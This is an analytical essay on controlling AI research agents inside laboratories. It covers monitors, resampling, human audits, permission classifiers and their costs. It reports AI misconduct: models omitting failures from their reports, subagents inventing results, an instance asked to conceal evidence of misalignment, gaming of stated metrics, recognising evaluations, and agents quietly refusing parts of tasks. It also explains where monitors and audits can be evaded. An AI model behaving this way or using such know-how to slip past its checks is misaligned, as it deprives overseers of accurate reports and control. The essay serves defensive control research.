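Suppose that 1% of tasks involve sabotage, and that a monitor flags 90% of those because they contain a choice it finds very odd. If it also flags 1% of honest tasks, as might be true of routine coding, a flagged task has about a 48% chance of being sabotaged. If it flags 30% of honest tasks, as might be true of open-ended research, the chance is only about 3%, so a flag is much weaker evidence even though the monitor detects the same share of sabotage.

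A weaker model is more useful as a monitor when it checks the agent's report against the logs than when it looks for odd choices. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. To catch such omissions, a monitor needs the logs as well as the summary, so that it can list every failed run and check whether the agent mentioned it. Readable reasoning makes this easier, but OpenAI reported that reasoning became less readable in GPT-6 Astra.

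### What untrusted monitoring needs

A monitor as capable as the agent may still be a poor judge, because the agent itself may not be able to tell good research from bad. The shadow evaluations are a rare test of this, since each agent regularly sent its paper to the reviewing subagent, apparently another copy of Opus 4.8.

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. Africa thought the traits in the persona paper looked "hand-picked", and so did the subagent. It also objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out a better one, which is essentially Nguyen's criticism.

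However, it misjudged how much the flaws mattered. It mostly returned a "weak reject", whereas the experts thought the papers should clearly be rejected. It also listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. An engineer who received a similar list from a monitor, with the missing refusal examples as item 17 of 30, might also overlook the most important problem.

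It is also unclear whether the subagent could recognise good work. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. One of the outside AI tools wrongly recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. A laboratory that uses several monitors should decide in advance what happens when they disagree, and shouldn't let the agent choose which to believe.

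Copies did better when they had facts to check. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which was told to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five before the final draft. In the detector project, the agent also investigated a result that seemed to overturn its conclusion and found a statistical error. These results are encouraging for a monitor with the same abilities as the agent, though the count excludes any misreport that both the agent and the researchers missed.

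A monitor that is able to recognise sabotage may still deliberately let it through if it shares the agent's aims. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no evident reason to protect each other's mistakes, so their checks provide little evidence about this danger. METR mentions that the incidents OpenAI reported to it for Sol included attempts to have another instance conceal evidence of misalignment. The laboratory should therefore control everything the monitor reads and not let the agent send it messages.

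A monitor from another developer may be less likely to share the agent's aims, but it won't necessarily have different weaknesses. Sol and Opus 4.8 come from competing companies, yet both ran experiments too small to support their conclusions and produced nothing that experts considered a real contribution. If Sol had monitored Opus 4.8, it might have accepted decisions that it would have made itself.

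The laboratory can get more direct evidence by planting faults in otherwise honest work and counting how many the monitor reports. If the monitor misses a fraction *m* of such faults, its chance of catching *n* in a row is

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

A monitor that misses 5% of faults has just under a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row, so one that catches all 60 probably misses fewer than one in twenty. To show that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, the laboratory would need to test it on about 300 faults without a miss. A script can plant hundreds of bugs in short programs, but a skilled person may need a day to construct one convincing fault in a two-day research project. At that rate, 300 faults would take one person more than a year of work.

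Such a test also covers only the kinds of fault the testers thought of, and it assumes the monitor behaves the same way on real work. That assumption is becoming harder to make, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. If the laboratory takes its planted cases from real projects and mixes them with the monitor's normal work, they should at least be harder to recognise.

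Outside evaluators may soon provide better evidence. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Finding that it would be detectable would support the use of both trusted and untrusted monitors, but it would not show whether those monitors can judge the research itself.

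### What resampling needs

The time and computation needed to repeat a step vary widely within a single project. Repeating one of the agent's commands takes seconds. If the long run on the second day uses eight processors for 12 hours, repeating it once takes 96 processor-hours, and repeating it five times takes 480. The persona agent's last experiment in the shadow evaluation used only three processors for nine hours, but repeating it five times would still have taken 135 processor-hours.

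Repeating whole projects is expensive. The two agents used about a third and two-fifths of their $3,000 budgets, so five more attempts at either project would have cost roughly $5,000 to $6,000 in model use, plus the computing. A large laboratory could afford that for an important result, but not for every task its agents complete.

The laboratory can avoid most of this computation by repeating only the agent's decisions, not the work that follows from them. The agent can rewrite a data filter in a few minutes, without a training run. Six filters may have completely different code, but the laboratory can apply them all to the same data and compare which examples each one deletes. It can also compare repeated versions of a list of settings or the wording of the final summary. It still has to return the agent to the same starting point each time, and OpenAI's experience with replaying old episodes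 suggests that this is rarely exact.

Repetition can expose only faults that the agent doesn't repeat. Suppose the agent has written a harmful filter and would do so again with probability *q* each time. If the laboratory asks for five more filters and becomes suspicious when at least three are harmless, its chance of noticing the first one depends very heavily on *q*:

| Chance that the agent repeats the harm | Chance that at least three of five new filters are harmless |
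|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | under 1% |

Resampling is therefore good at catching occasional lapses and very poor at catching a consistent saboteur. It is also very poor at catching honest mistakes that recur across runs. Kirgis and colleagues observed similar failures in all five of their runs, two of them early trials, so comparing the runs would probably not have revealed that the research was poor.

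For experiments, the laboratory also has to know how much results vary by chance. If repeated runs of a recipe normally differ by half a point and one scores two points above the rest, somebody should look at that run. Small but important changes are harder to detect. Suppose the laboratory tests the old and new models on 500 dangerous requests, and each refuses about 95% of them. The measured difference could be as large as 2.7 percentage points by chance, so a filter that lowered refusals by one point would probably go unnoticed.

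Comparing agents' plans is least useful for judging their choice of research question. One agent might try to raise the coding score by removing poor examples, and another by changing the order in which the model sees the good ones. Both plans could be sound, so the difference between them is not evidence of sabotage. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to Sol, it found and used real data that had changed over time, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. Sol's choice was better, but a program that only compared the two plans would have detected the difference without identifying which plan was wrong.

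### Which measure suits which work

| Kind of work | Trusted monitoring | Untrusted monitoring | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Strongest here, because checking is much easier than writing | Can find subtler bugs, unless it shares the agent's blind spots | Strongest here, because repeats are cheap and easy to compare |
| Experiments with a clear metric | Can compare the report with the logs, but may accept a misleading score | Strongest here, because it can follow the method and has records to check | Useful for short runs, too expensive for most long ones |
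| Choices of question or interpretation | Weak, because the monitor may not follow the argument | Can identify flaws but may misjudge their importance | Weak, because sound plans can differ and poor ones can agree |

Most of an agent's work falls in the first two rows. Of the roughly 2,000 decisions in the two-day task, perhaps a dozen concern what to try next or what a result means. A monitor that judged all the others correctly would have a success rate above 99%, but could still misjudge the choices that determine whether the new model refuses dangerous requests. Laboratories that test their monitors should therefore report results separately for each kind of work, since a single average will mostly reflect the easy cases.

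The engineer can also make some of those dozen choices easier to check. For example, the engineer can replace "make nothing else worse", which is open to interpretation, with "keep the refusal rate within three points of the current model's", which even a fairly weak monitor can check. Before starting an experiment, the agent can record its hypotheses and what results would lead it to revise them. Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance in the shadow evaluation and reported a negative result when they failed.

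This has limits. An agent may satisfy the stated metric in a way nobody intended, as Sol often did in METR's tests. The engineer can also list only the side effects she has thought of. If the new recipe makes the model worse at admitting uncertainty and nobody has a measure for that, a monitor has nothing to compare the result with.

How much this matters depends on how much of AI development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If a laboratory makes most of its progress by improving well-defined scores, monitors can check much of the agents' work. For now, people also make most high-level decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. But some of the evidence behind those decisions is hard for anyone to interpret. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how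 to put it together.

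## Whether people can check enough of the work

When monitors can't tell whether a piece of research is sound, the laboratory needs a person to judge it. The experts who rejected the two papers recognised how serious the faults were, while the AI reviewers mostly didn't. But a laboratory has far fewer experts than agents, so action auditing depends on which small part of the work people check and how carefully they check it.

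Approving an action in advance can prevent harm, but the agent may be waiting, so the reviewer is under pressure to answer quickly. Reviewing it afterwards allows more time, but the harm may already be done. According to a news item on the investing platform Webull, Anthropic's August risk report includes a case in which agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. If the engineer's recipe went unreviewed for that long, another team might already be training with it.

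### Approving one command at a time

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people vet an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous ran.

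The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding a tester after the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two may tend to miss the same kinds of commands. Six commands are too few to be sure.

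An engineer might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and lost nothing by approving the wrong command. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. An engineer whose colleagues depend on the cluster is accountable in that way.

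Anthropic also sells the classifier, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the study. Those counts matter because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every dangerous command. Fatigue also may not have caused the decline over a session, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

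The gap is still too large for these problems to explain easily. An engineer who caught commands at three times the testers' rate would catch about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate. Anthropic found a smaller difference in the same direction among customers working on real projects. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

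Users know what they meant, which gives them one advantage over the classifier. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses on real actions, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the repository's history. A prompt that asks her whether she intended the overwrite makes much better use of what only she knows than one that shows her a line of shell code and an "approve" button.

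Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This makes sense only if they review the changes much more carefully than the testers did.

### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, up from 93% in an earlier count, and many have loosened their settings so that the tool asks less often. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

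A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The rejection rate for plans shows that many people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. It doesn't prove that they are good at finding danger, because a user may reject a plan to get a different feature or a simpler design.

This is a good reason to focus human attention on a few large decisions. Approving all 2,000 decisions in the two-day task at ten seconds each would take the engineer about five and a half hours, and nearly all the prompts would come after the fiftieth. In the same time, she could spend more than an hour on each of five decisions.

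The engineer needs requests she can judge as well as fewer of them, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. She can read a plan to "remove low-quality examples" and ask how the agent will define quality and whether a refusal could count as a poor answer. When the filter later runs as a single command, little in the prompt would lead her to ask either question.

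Since a plan can't show what the agent decides to do later, somebody also has to check the finished work against it.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Pull requests are a natural place for people to check agents' work, since nothing reaches the shared repository until somebody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies pull request review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

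By April 2026, each active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but its number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
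| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

Because the total grew so much, the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written reviewer comment also rose, by about 1.7 times, but most of that increase came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. AI let each developer submit much more code but barely changed how much each reviewer could examine closely.

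He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Neither figure is good evidence that the lighter review did no harm. A steady merge rate may mean only that reviewers have become more lenient. Developers undo a change after noticing a problem, but a recipe that raises the coding score while weakening refusals might never cause a problem that its users notice.

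Rare sabotage would also be very hard to detect from rates like these. If one pull request in a thousand contained sabotage and the company found and reversed every one, the share of pull requests reversed would rise by a tenth of a percentage point. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain. They also consider the company an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, so its gains in output are probably larger than most companies would see.

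The same trend appears in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations and found that regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, so a laboratory that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have missed most of the decline.

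Laboratories publish less code to study, but their staff describe similar pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Reviewers are also using AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments autonomously. The survey provides no evidence that these tools remove the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. The interviews suggest that people adopt them because they already have too much to review.

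A reviewer who relies on AI in this way is partly acting as a monitor, with a monitor's weaknesses. If the engineer asks another copy of the agent's model what the data filter does, she may get a clear explanation that overlooks the same fault. She would learn more by reading 50 of the deleted examples herself.

### How many reviewers a laboratory would need

A laboratory could instead have people look only at tasks that a monitor flags. The number of full-time reviewers this requires is

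tasks per day × share flagged × hours per case ÷ 8.

Suppose that 30,000 agents each finish one task a day, monitors flag 1% of the tasks, and each flagged task takes 20 minutes to review. The 300 cases then take 100 hours a day, or about 12 full-time reviewers. A large laboratory could easily afford that. But the answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Time per case | 1% flagged | 5% flagged | 30% flagged |
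|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | about 12 | about 62 | 375 |
| 2 hours | 75 | 375 | 2,250 |
| 8 hours | 300 | 1,500 | 9,000 |

Twenty minutes may be enough to decide whether an agent should have deleted a folder, but not whether a two-day research project reached a sound conclusion, since experts needed days to grade the shadow evaluations. The work most likely to need a long review is also the hardest for monitors to judge, so long cases and high flag rates will often occur together. These totals also assume that people can concentrate for eight hours a day. If they can manage only four, every number in the table doubles, and covering weekends would add another 40%.

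A flag rate of 1% is fairly optimistic. Anthropic's figures for August show more than a billion decisions and one block in about 47,000, or nearly 700 blocks a day. At 20 minutes per block, the company would need about 29 reviewers for that monitor alone. The company doesn't need them at present because the agent normally receives the refusal and tries something else without involving anyone.

Far fewer cases reach people through Anthropic's offline monitoring, about 50 trajectories a week according to ai.rud.is. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 17 hours to read, less than half of one person's working week. The example with 300 cases a day would produce 42 times as many cases a week. Anthropic could clearly have people read more, which would show how many genuine cases its filters discard.

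### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

More reviewers will help only if they judge correctly what they read. At Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correct automated flags on training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed or why. Workload may have contributed, since a person had to decide on each flag, and reviewers may also have grown used to false alarms. If only 15 of 300 flags are genuine, a reviewer can quickly dismiss them all and still be right 95% of the time.

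Reviewers can undo much of a monitor's work by wrongly dismissing its flags. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful tasks and reviewers dismiss a third of those flags, together they catch 60%. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 67%.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more accurate. Reviewers will probably spend longer on each case under the stricter criteria, but more accurate flags should leave them with fewer cases. A laboratory could also add known faults to the reviewers' queue, as it would to test a monitor, and count how many they dismiss. This would give the reviewers a reason to expect some flags to be correct and help the laboratory judge how far to trust their decisions.

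### Auditing the two-day task

The engineer can choose what to audit at random, by risk or by milestone. Suppose she has about two hours for the fine-tuning task, and one of the agent's 2,000 steps edits the shared configuration file.

If she reads 30 steps at random, she has a 1.5% chance of seeing that edit. Reading 60 steps at two minutes each would use up her two hours and raise the chance to only 3%. Random audits are much better at revealing how often something goes wrong across many tasks. The chance of finding at least one fault rises with every recipe an auditor reads, as it does with repeated attempts at sabotage.

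Bodkin and colleagues calculate that when 5% of cases are faulty, 45 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one, and 90 audits give a 99% chance. When 25% are faulty, the same chances take 9 and 17 audits. But if only one case in a thousand were faulty, a 90% chance would take about 2,300 audits. A fairly small number of random audits can therefore expose a widespread decline in quality, but would probably miss a saboteur who acts rarely.

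Auditing by risk makes much better use of the engineer's time on a single task. A simple program could list every deletion of training data, every edit outside the agent's own folder and every failed run that the summary omits. If this produced 40 steps, she could read them all in 80 minutes, and both the configuration edit and the data filter would be among them. She might still miss test questions that had entered the training data through an ordinary-looking download. The list also wouldn't include poor decisions about what to try next, because they rarely leave an obvious mark in the log. An agent that knew the rules could try to work around them, so it helps to add a few random steps to the list that the agent can't predict.

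The third approach is to stop the agent where a person's decision matters most. The engineer might spend 20 minutes on the plan, half an hour on the filter and the early results before the long run begins, and an hour on the finished recipe before anyone merges it. At the second stop, she could ask for the refusal rate from the short runs and see that it had fallen, before the agent used 12 hours of computing time on the flawed data. A similar stop might have helped in the shadow evaluations, where the persona agent ended its exploration after five of the 42 hours it had planned. An expert could have objected with more than five days left.

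Milestones leave long gaps between checks, however. When the agent edits the configuration file during the night, the engineer won't see the change until the next milestone. By then, other teams might have lost hours of logs. An affordance limit that stops the agent from editing the file is much better protection than any audit. The agent also prepares most of what the engineer sees at each milestone, so she should take the list of deleted examples and failed runs directly from the logs.

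For this task, checking the three milestones is probably the best use of most of the engineer's time. That takes 110 minutes, which leaves ten for the riskiest steps, starting with any edit to a shared file. Random audits make more sense across the whole laboratory. Someone other than the engineer should choose and read the sample, because she wants her recipe to succeed.

Whether engineers can keep this up depends on how many agents each of them directs. In August, the interactive agents an Anthropic employee directed worked six times as many hours as the employee. Over two eight-hour days, that is 96 agent hours, or two tasks like the engineer's. Reviewing three milestones for both would take nearly four hours, just under a quarter of her working time. If the ratio doubled, reviews would take just under half her time, and she would have to skip milestones or start fewer tasks. A central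 team couldn't take over the reviews, because if all 30,000 agents were on two-day tasks, 15,000 would finish each day, and reviewing their milestones would occupy about 3,400 people.

### Whether the reviewer understands the work

An engineer can attend every milestone and still approve a recipe she doesn't understand. Bodkin and colleagues point out that for Claude to "lead" work, as they quote the definition, a person must supervise, correct and approve the work but need not understand it. Delegating the work may also make it harder for people to learn. They cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

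As a remedy, they propose auditing the people. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and study it without telling the team. They would then call the team to a meeting at short notice, perhaps for 90 minutes, and question them much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. Together, the team members would have to explain the design, the code and their decisions in depth, and show that they had properly considered the results. They would not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

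In the fine-tuning example, an auditor might ask why the filter deleted 4,000 examples and what kinds they were. An engineer who had read only the two-page summary would fail, and the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on the recipe until she could answer. After repeated failures, the laboratory could suspend her team's authority to release anything. The auditors would not blame individuals, partly so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

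The meeting tests whether people understand the recipe, but they may understand it well and still miss a carefully hidden fault. It could also become a formality if the auditors lack expertise or depend on the laboratory's goodwill for access. No laboratory has tried the method yet, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failed audit would not restrict development.

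## What control costs in useful work

Control measures make agents less useful. An engineer who spends two hours auditing a fine-tuning task has two hours less for her own research. Other losses are harder to see. A monitor uses computing power, a false stop can leave an agent idle overnight, and an agent that can't reach the right data may produce a weaker result without anyone knowing what it would otherwise have found.

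| Cost | Measures that incur it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trusted and untrusted monitoring, resampling | How much the monitor reads, and how often the agent repeats a step |
| Delay | Any check before an action, including monitoring, resampling and advance approval | The number of checks, and whether a person has to answer |
| False stops | Trusted and untrusted monitoring, resampling | The number of actions checked |
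| Lost access | Affordance limits | How unpredictable the research is |
| Human time | Mainly action auditing, but also monitors' flags and requests for permission | The number of cases and the depth of each review |
| Pauses | Any of the five, when it fails or isn't ready | How much of the laboratory's work depends on agents |

### Computing

Untrusted monitoring usually costs more than trusted monitoring for the same amount of reading, because the monitor is probably as expensive to run as the agent. But checking work can take much less computation than producing it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation the automatic reviewer that reads every pull request at OpenAI could use. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, even with a small fraction of the tokens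 (the pieces of text a model processes) that the agent had used to write the code.

Giving the reviewer a larger computing budget mostly reduced false alarms, so a laboratory can partly choose between using more computing and accepting more interruptions. As the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, so the computing saved by a smaller budget is less certain for internal agents, whose code is written by models.

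Anthropic says only that auto mode's classifier uses "a small number of extra tokens" for each action it checks, but many checks can add up. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complains that an automatic reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the customer had chosen. This is a single report, and turn counts don't measure computing because a turn can be very short.

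Resampling is more expensive because the agent has to do the work again. If a laboratory asks for five more versions of one in every twenty decisions, the cost of making decisions rises by 25%, not counting any experiments it repeats.

### Fewer false stops, more misses

In March 2026 Anthropic published the clearest figures on the tradeoff between safety and convenience in a monitor. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks only the actions the first stage flagged.

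| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False stops on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage cut false stops from about 850 to about 40 but more than doubled the miss rate. The higher rate is quite uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Nine misses in 52 would be compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

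Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often agents overreach. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful. For every 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false stops and lets through an extra 0.104 harmful actions, so it prevents

810 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 7,800

false stops for each additional miss. If each false stop wastes a minute of an agent's time, the laboratory saves 130 agent-hours per miss. That is a good bargain if the typical miss ruins a few files, and a terrible one if it exposes a model's weights. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the saving would be only 13 hours.

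A laboratory can make different tradeoffs for different commands. In the two-day task, it could use both stages for most commands but let the stricter first stage alone decide on any command that touches the scoring script or other people's jobs. Those commands are probably rare enough that the engineer could tolerate a false stop on one in twelve of them.

Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. Few users may review that carefully, since the 1,053 testers caught few dangerous commands.

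### How length multiplies false stops

At a false-stop rate of 0.4%, a task with 1,000 checked actions meets four false stops on average. If errors are independent, its chance of meeting at least one is

1 − 0.996^1000 ≈ 98%.

With the first stage alone, the same task would meet 85. It would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions.

The calculation counts only actions that the classifier checks. Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those in its own project without a check, so a task with 1,000 checked actions may include many more unchecked ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which agents work freely inside a sandbox and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, only 720 needed review,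 which suggests how many actions can go unchecked.

If the fine-tuning agent's 2,000 decisions followed the same pattern, 144 would need review. At Anthropic's false-stop rate of 0.4%, the agent would be wrongly stopped less than once on average, compared with eight times if the monitor checked every decision. An affordance limit can therefore reduce monitoring and false stops, but it leaves most actions unchecked when they happen. For example, a harmful data filter could run entirely inside the sandbox, so another safeguard would have to catch it.

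Customers' experience is a poor guide to how well auto mode's classifier works on long tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But mistaken blocks alone would produce the same figure if a typical session had about 26 checked actions. Gusto can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

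### What happens after a stop

Four false stops may delay a project by four minutes or ruin it, depending on what the agent can do next. If the agent can see why the monitor blocked an action and try another route, each stop adds roughly one action. If it has to wait for a person, the average wait is about 5.4 hours, as in the earlier example of permission requests.

The cost is far higher if a stop ends the task and the agent has to start again. To finish 1,000 actions in a row without a stop, the agent would need on average

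(0.996^−1000 − 1) ÷ 0.004 ≈ 13,500 actions.

| After each false stop | Average extra cost for a task of 1,000 checked actions |
|---|---|
| The agent tries another route | About 4 actions |
| The agent waits for a person | About 22 hours |
| The agent starts again from the beginning | About 12,500 actions |

Saving progress at regular intervals would greatly reduce the last figure, but that figure is still a good reason to design monitors that refuse an action without ending the session, at least when the action looks like a mistake. An agent that seems to be attempting sabotage should not get another try.

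Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. At that rate, an agent on the two-day task would stop for the engineer 0.6 times on average, adding a little over three hours of waiting.

With manual approval, the agent would interrupt her 144 times during the same task, about once every 20 minutes. It would stop soon after she went home each evening, so 48 hours of work would take at least six working days. Trębacz and colleagues say their system stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual approval would require. Vorwerck says Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its old default. The two ratios aren't comparable because one company counted requests for approval and the other measured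 working time.

Some of the reviewer's refusals are correct, and its rate of false stops is probably low. In a separate sample, it approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, and some of the other 0.9% may have been requests that a user should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their system is not meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. A monitor designed to catch such a model might have to read much more of the work and interrupt it more often.

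A retry can also take hours, for example when the agent writes its own substitute for a missing package. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a setting for locked-down systems that makes Claude Code refuse anything that would normally require the user's approval. Nobody has to wait for an answer, but the agent loses access to those actions and may never do some of the useful work.

### The limit set by review

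Human review limits how much faster a project can become, however fast the agent is. If review takes a share *r* of the original time and agents speed up everything else by a factor *s*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *s*).

This is Amdahl's law from computer engineering. As *s* grows without limit, the overall speed-up approaches 1/*r*. If review takes 20% of the original time, no agent can make the whole process more than five times faster, and if it takes 40%, the limit is 2.5 times. An agent that did the rest of the work ten times faster would speed up the whole process by about 3.6 times in the first case and 2.2 times in the second.

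Suppose the engineer would need two working weeks, or 80 hours, to improve the recipe by hand. A two-hour audit takes 2.5% of that time, which limits the speed-up to 40 times. A two-day review takes 20% and limits it to 5 times, and a four-day review takes 40% and limits it to 2.5 times. The experts who graded the shadow evaluations needed days, which suggests that the lower limits are realistic for open-ended research that a laboratory wants to check properly.

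If each project needs 16 hours of the engineer's attention, she can finish at most five in the 80 hours that one used to take, however many agents she runs. To finish more, the laboratory has to review each project less thoroughly, make the work easier to check, or review only some of it.

Waiting for human input also limits how much time faster agents can save. Anthropic's agents already spend around 80% of their session time waiting for it. If that wait stayed the same, even an infinitely fast agent would complete its sessions only 1.25 times as fast. Some of the waiting probably comes from agents that have finished and are waiting for a new task, so the true limit is likely less severe.

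### What happens to output

Customers on Claude Code's Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic did not assign users to auto mode at random, so developers who chose it may already have been more productive or had more work that suited an agent.

The figure compares auto mode with customers' other settings, which for many means manual approval. Even if auto mode caused the whole difference, the figure would mainly suggest how much work people lose by clicking through prompts. If manual approval were the only alternative, it would deliver 80% as many pull requests as auto mode. Measuring how much auto mode's monitor reduces output would require a comparison with similar agents that had no monitor.

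Pull requests are also not yet finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared the later activity of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

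The gap is slightly smaller than those figures suggest. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software. The fairer comparison leaves those agents out and sets a 140% rise in commits against a 30% rise in releases, so most of the extra code still didn't lead to extra releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages people still carry out, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In their model, even unlimited AI output at one stage produces only a limited gain at the next.

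The same model suggests which costs of control matter most. Assume, for illustration, that AI output and human effort have equal weight, and that AI output has already grown to 2.4 times its original level:

| Change | Loss of finished work |
|---|---|
| Agents produce 10% less | Under 1% |
| People have 10% less time for their part | About 9% |

On these assumptions, a laboratory should use computing and agents' time freely if this saves its engineers' time. A monitor that slows the fine-tuning agent by 10% reduces the laboratory's output only a little, but one that gives the engineer an extra hour of false alarms each day reduces it far more, even if the agent never stops. However, the equal weights are only a guess. The study also has only indirect evidence of quality, and it covers public software, whereas a laboratory's agents mostly write internal code.

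Faster work can create problems later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that when projects adopted coding agents, automatic warnings about possible faults in the code rose by about 18% and the code's complexity by about 35%, even where the gains in speed faded. A laboratory that measured usefulness by counting merged changes would count this code only as a gain. It would also count thorough review only as a loss, even if the review prevented some of that complexity.

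### Reassigned engineers and paused work

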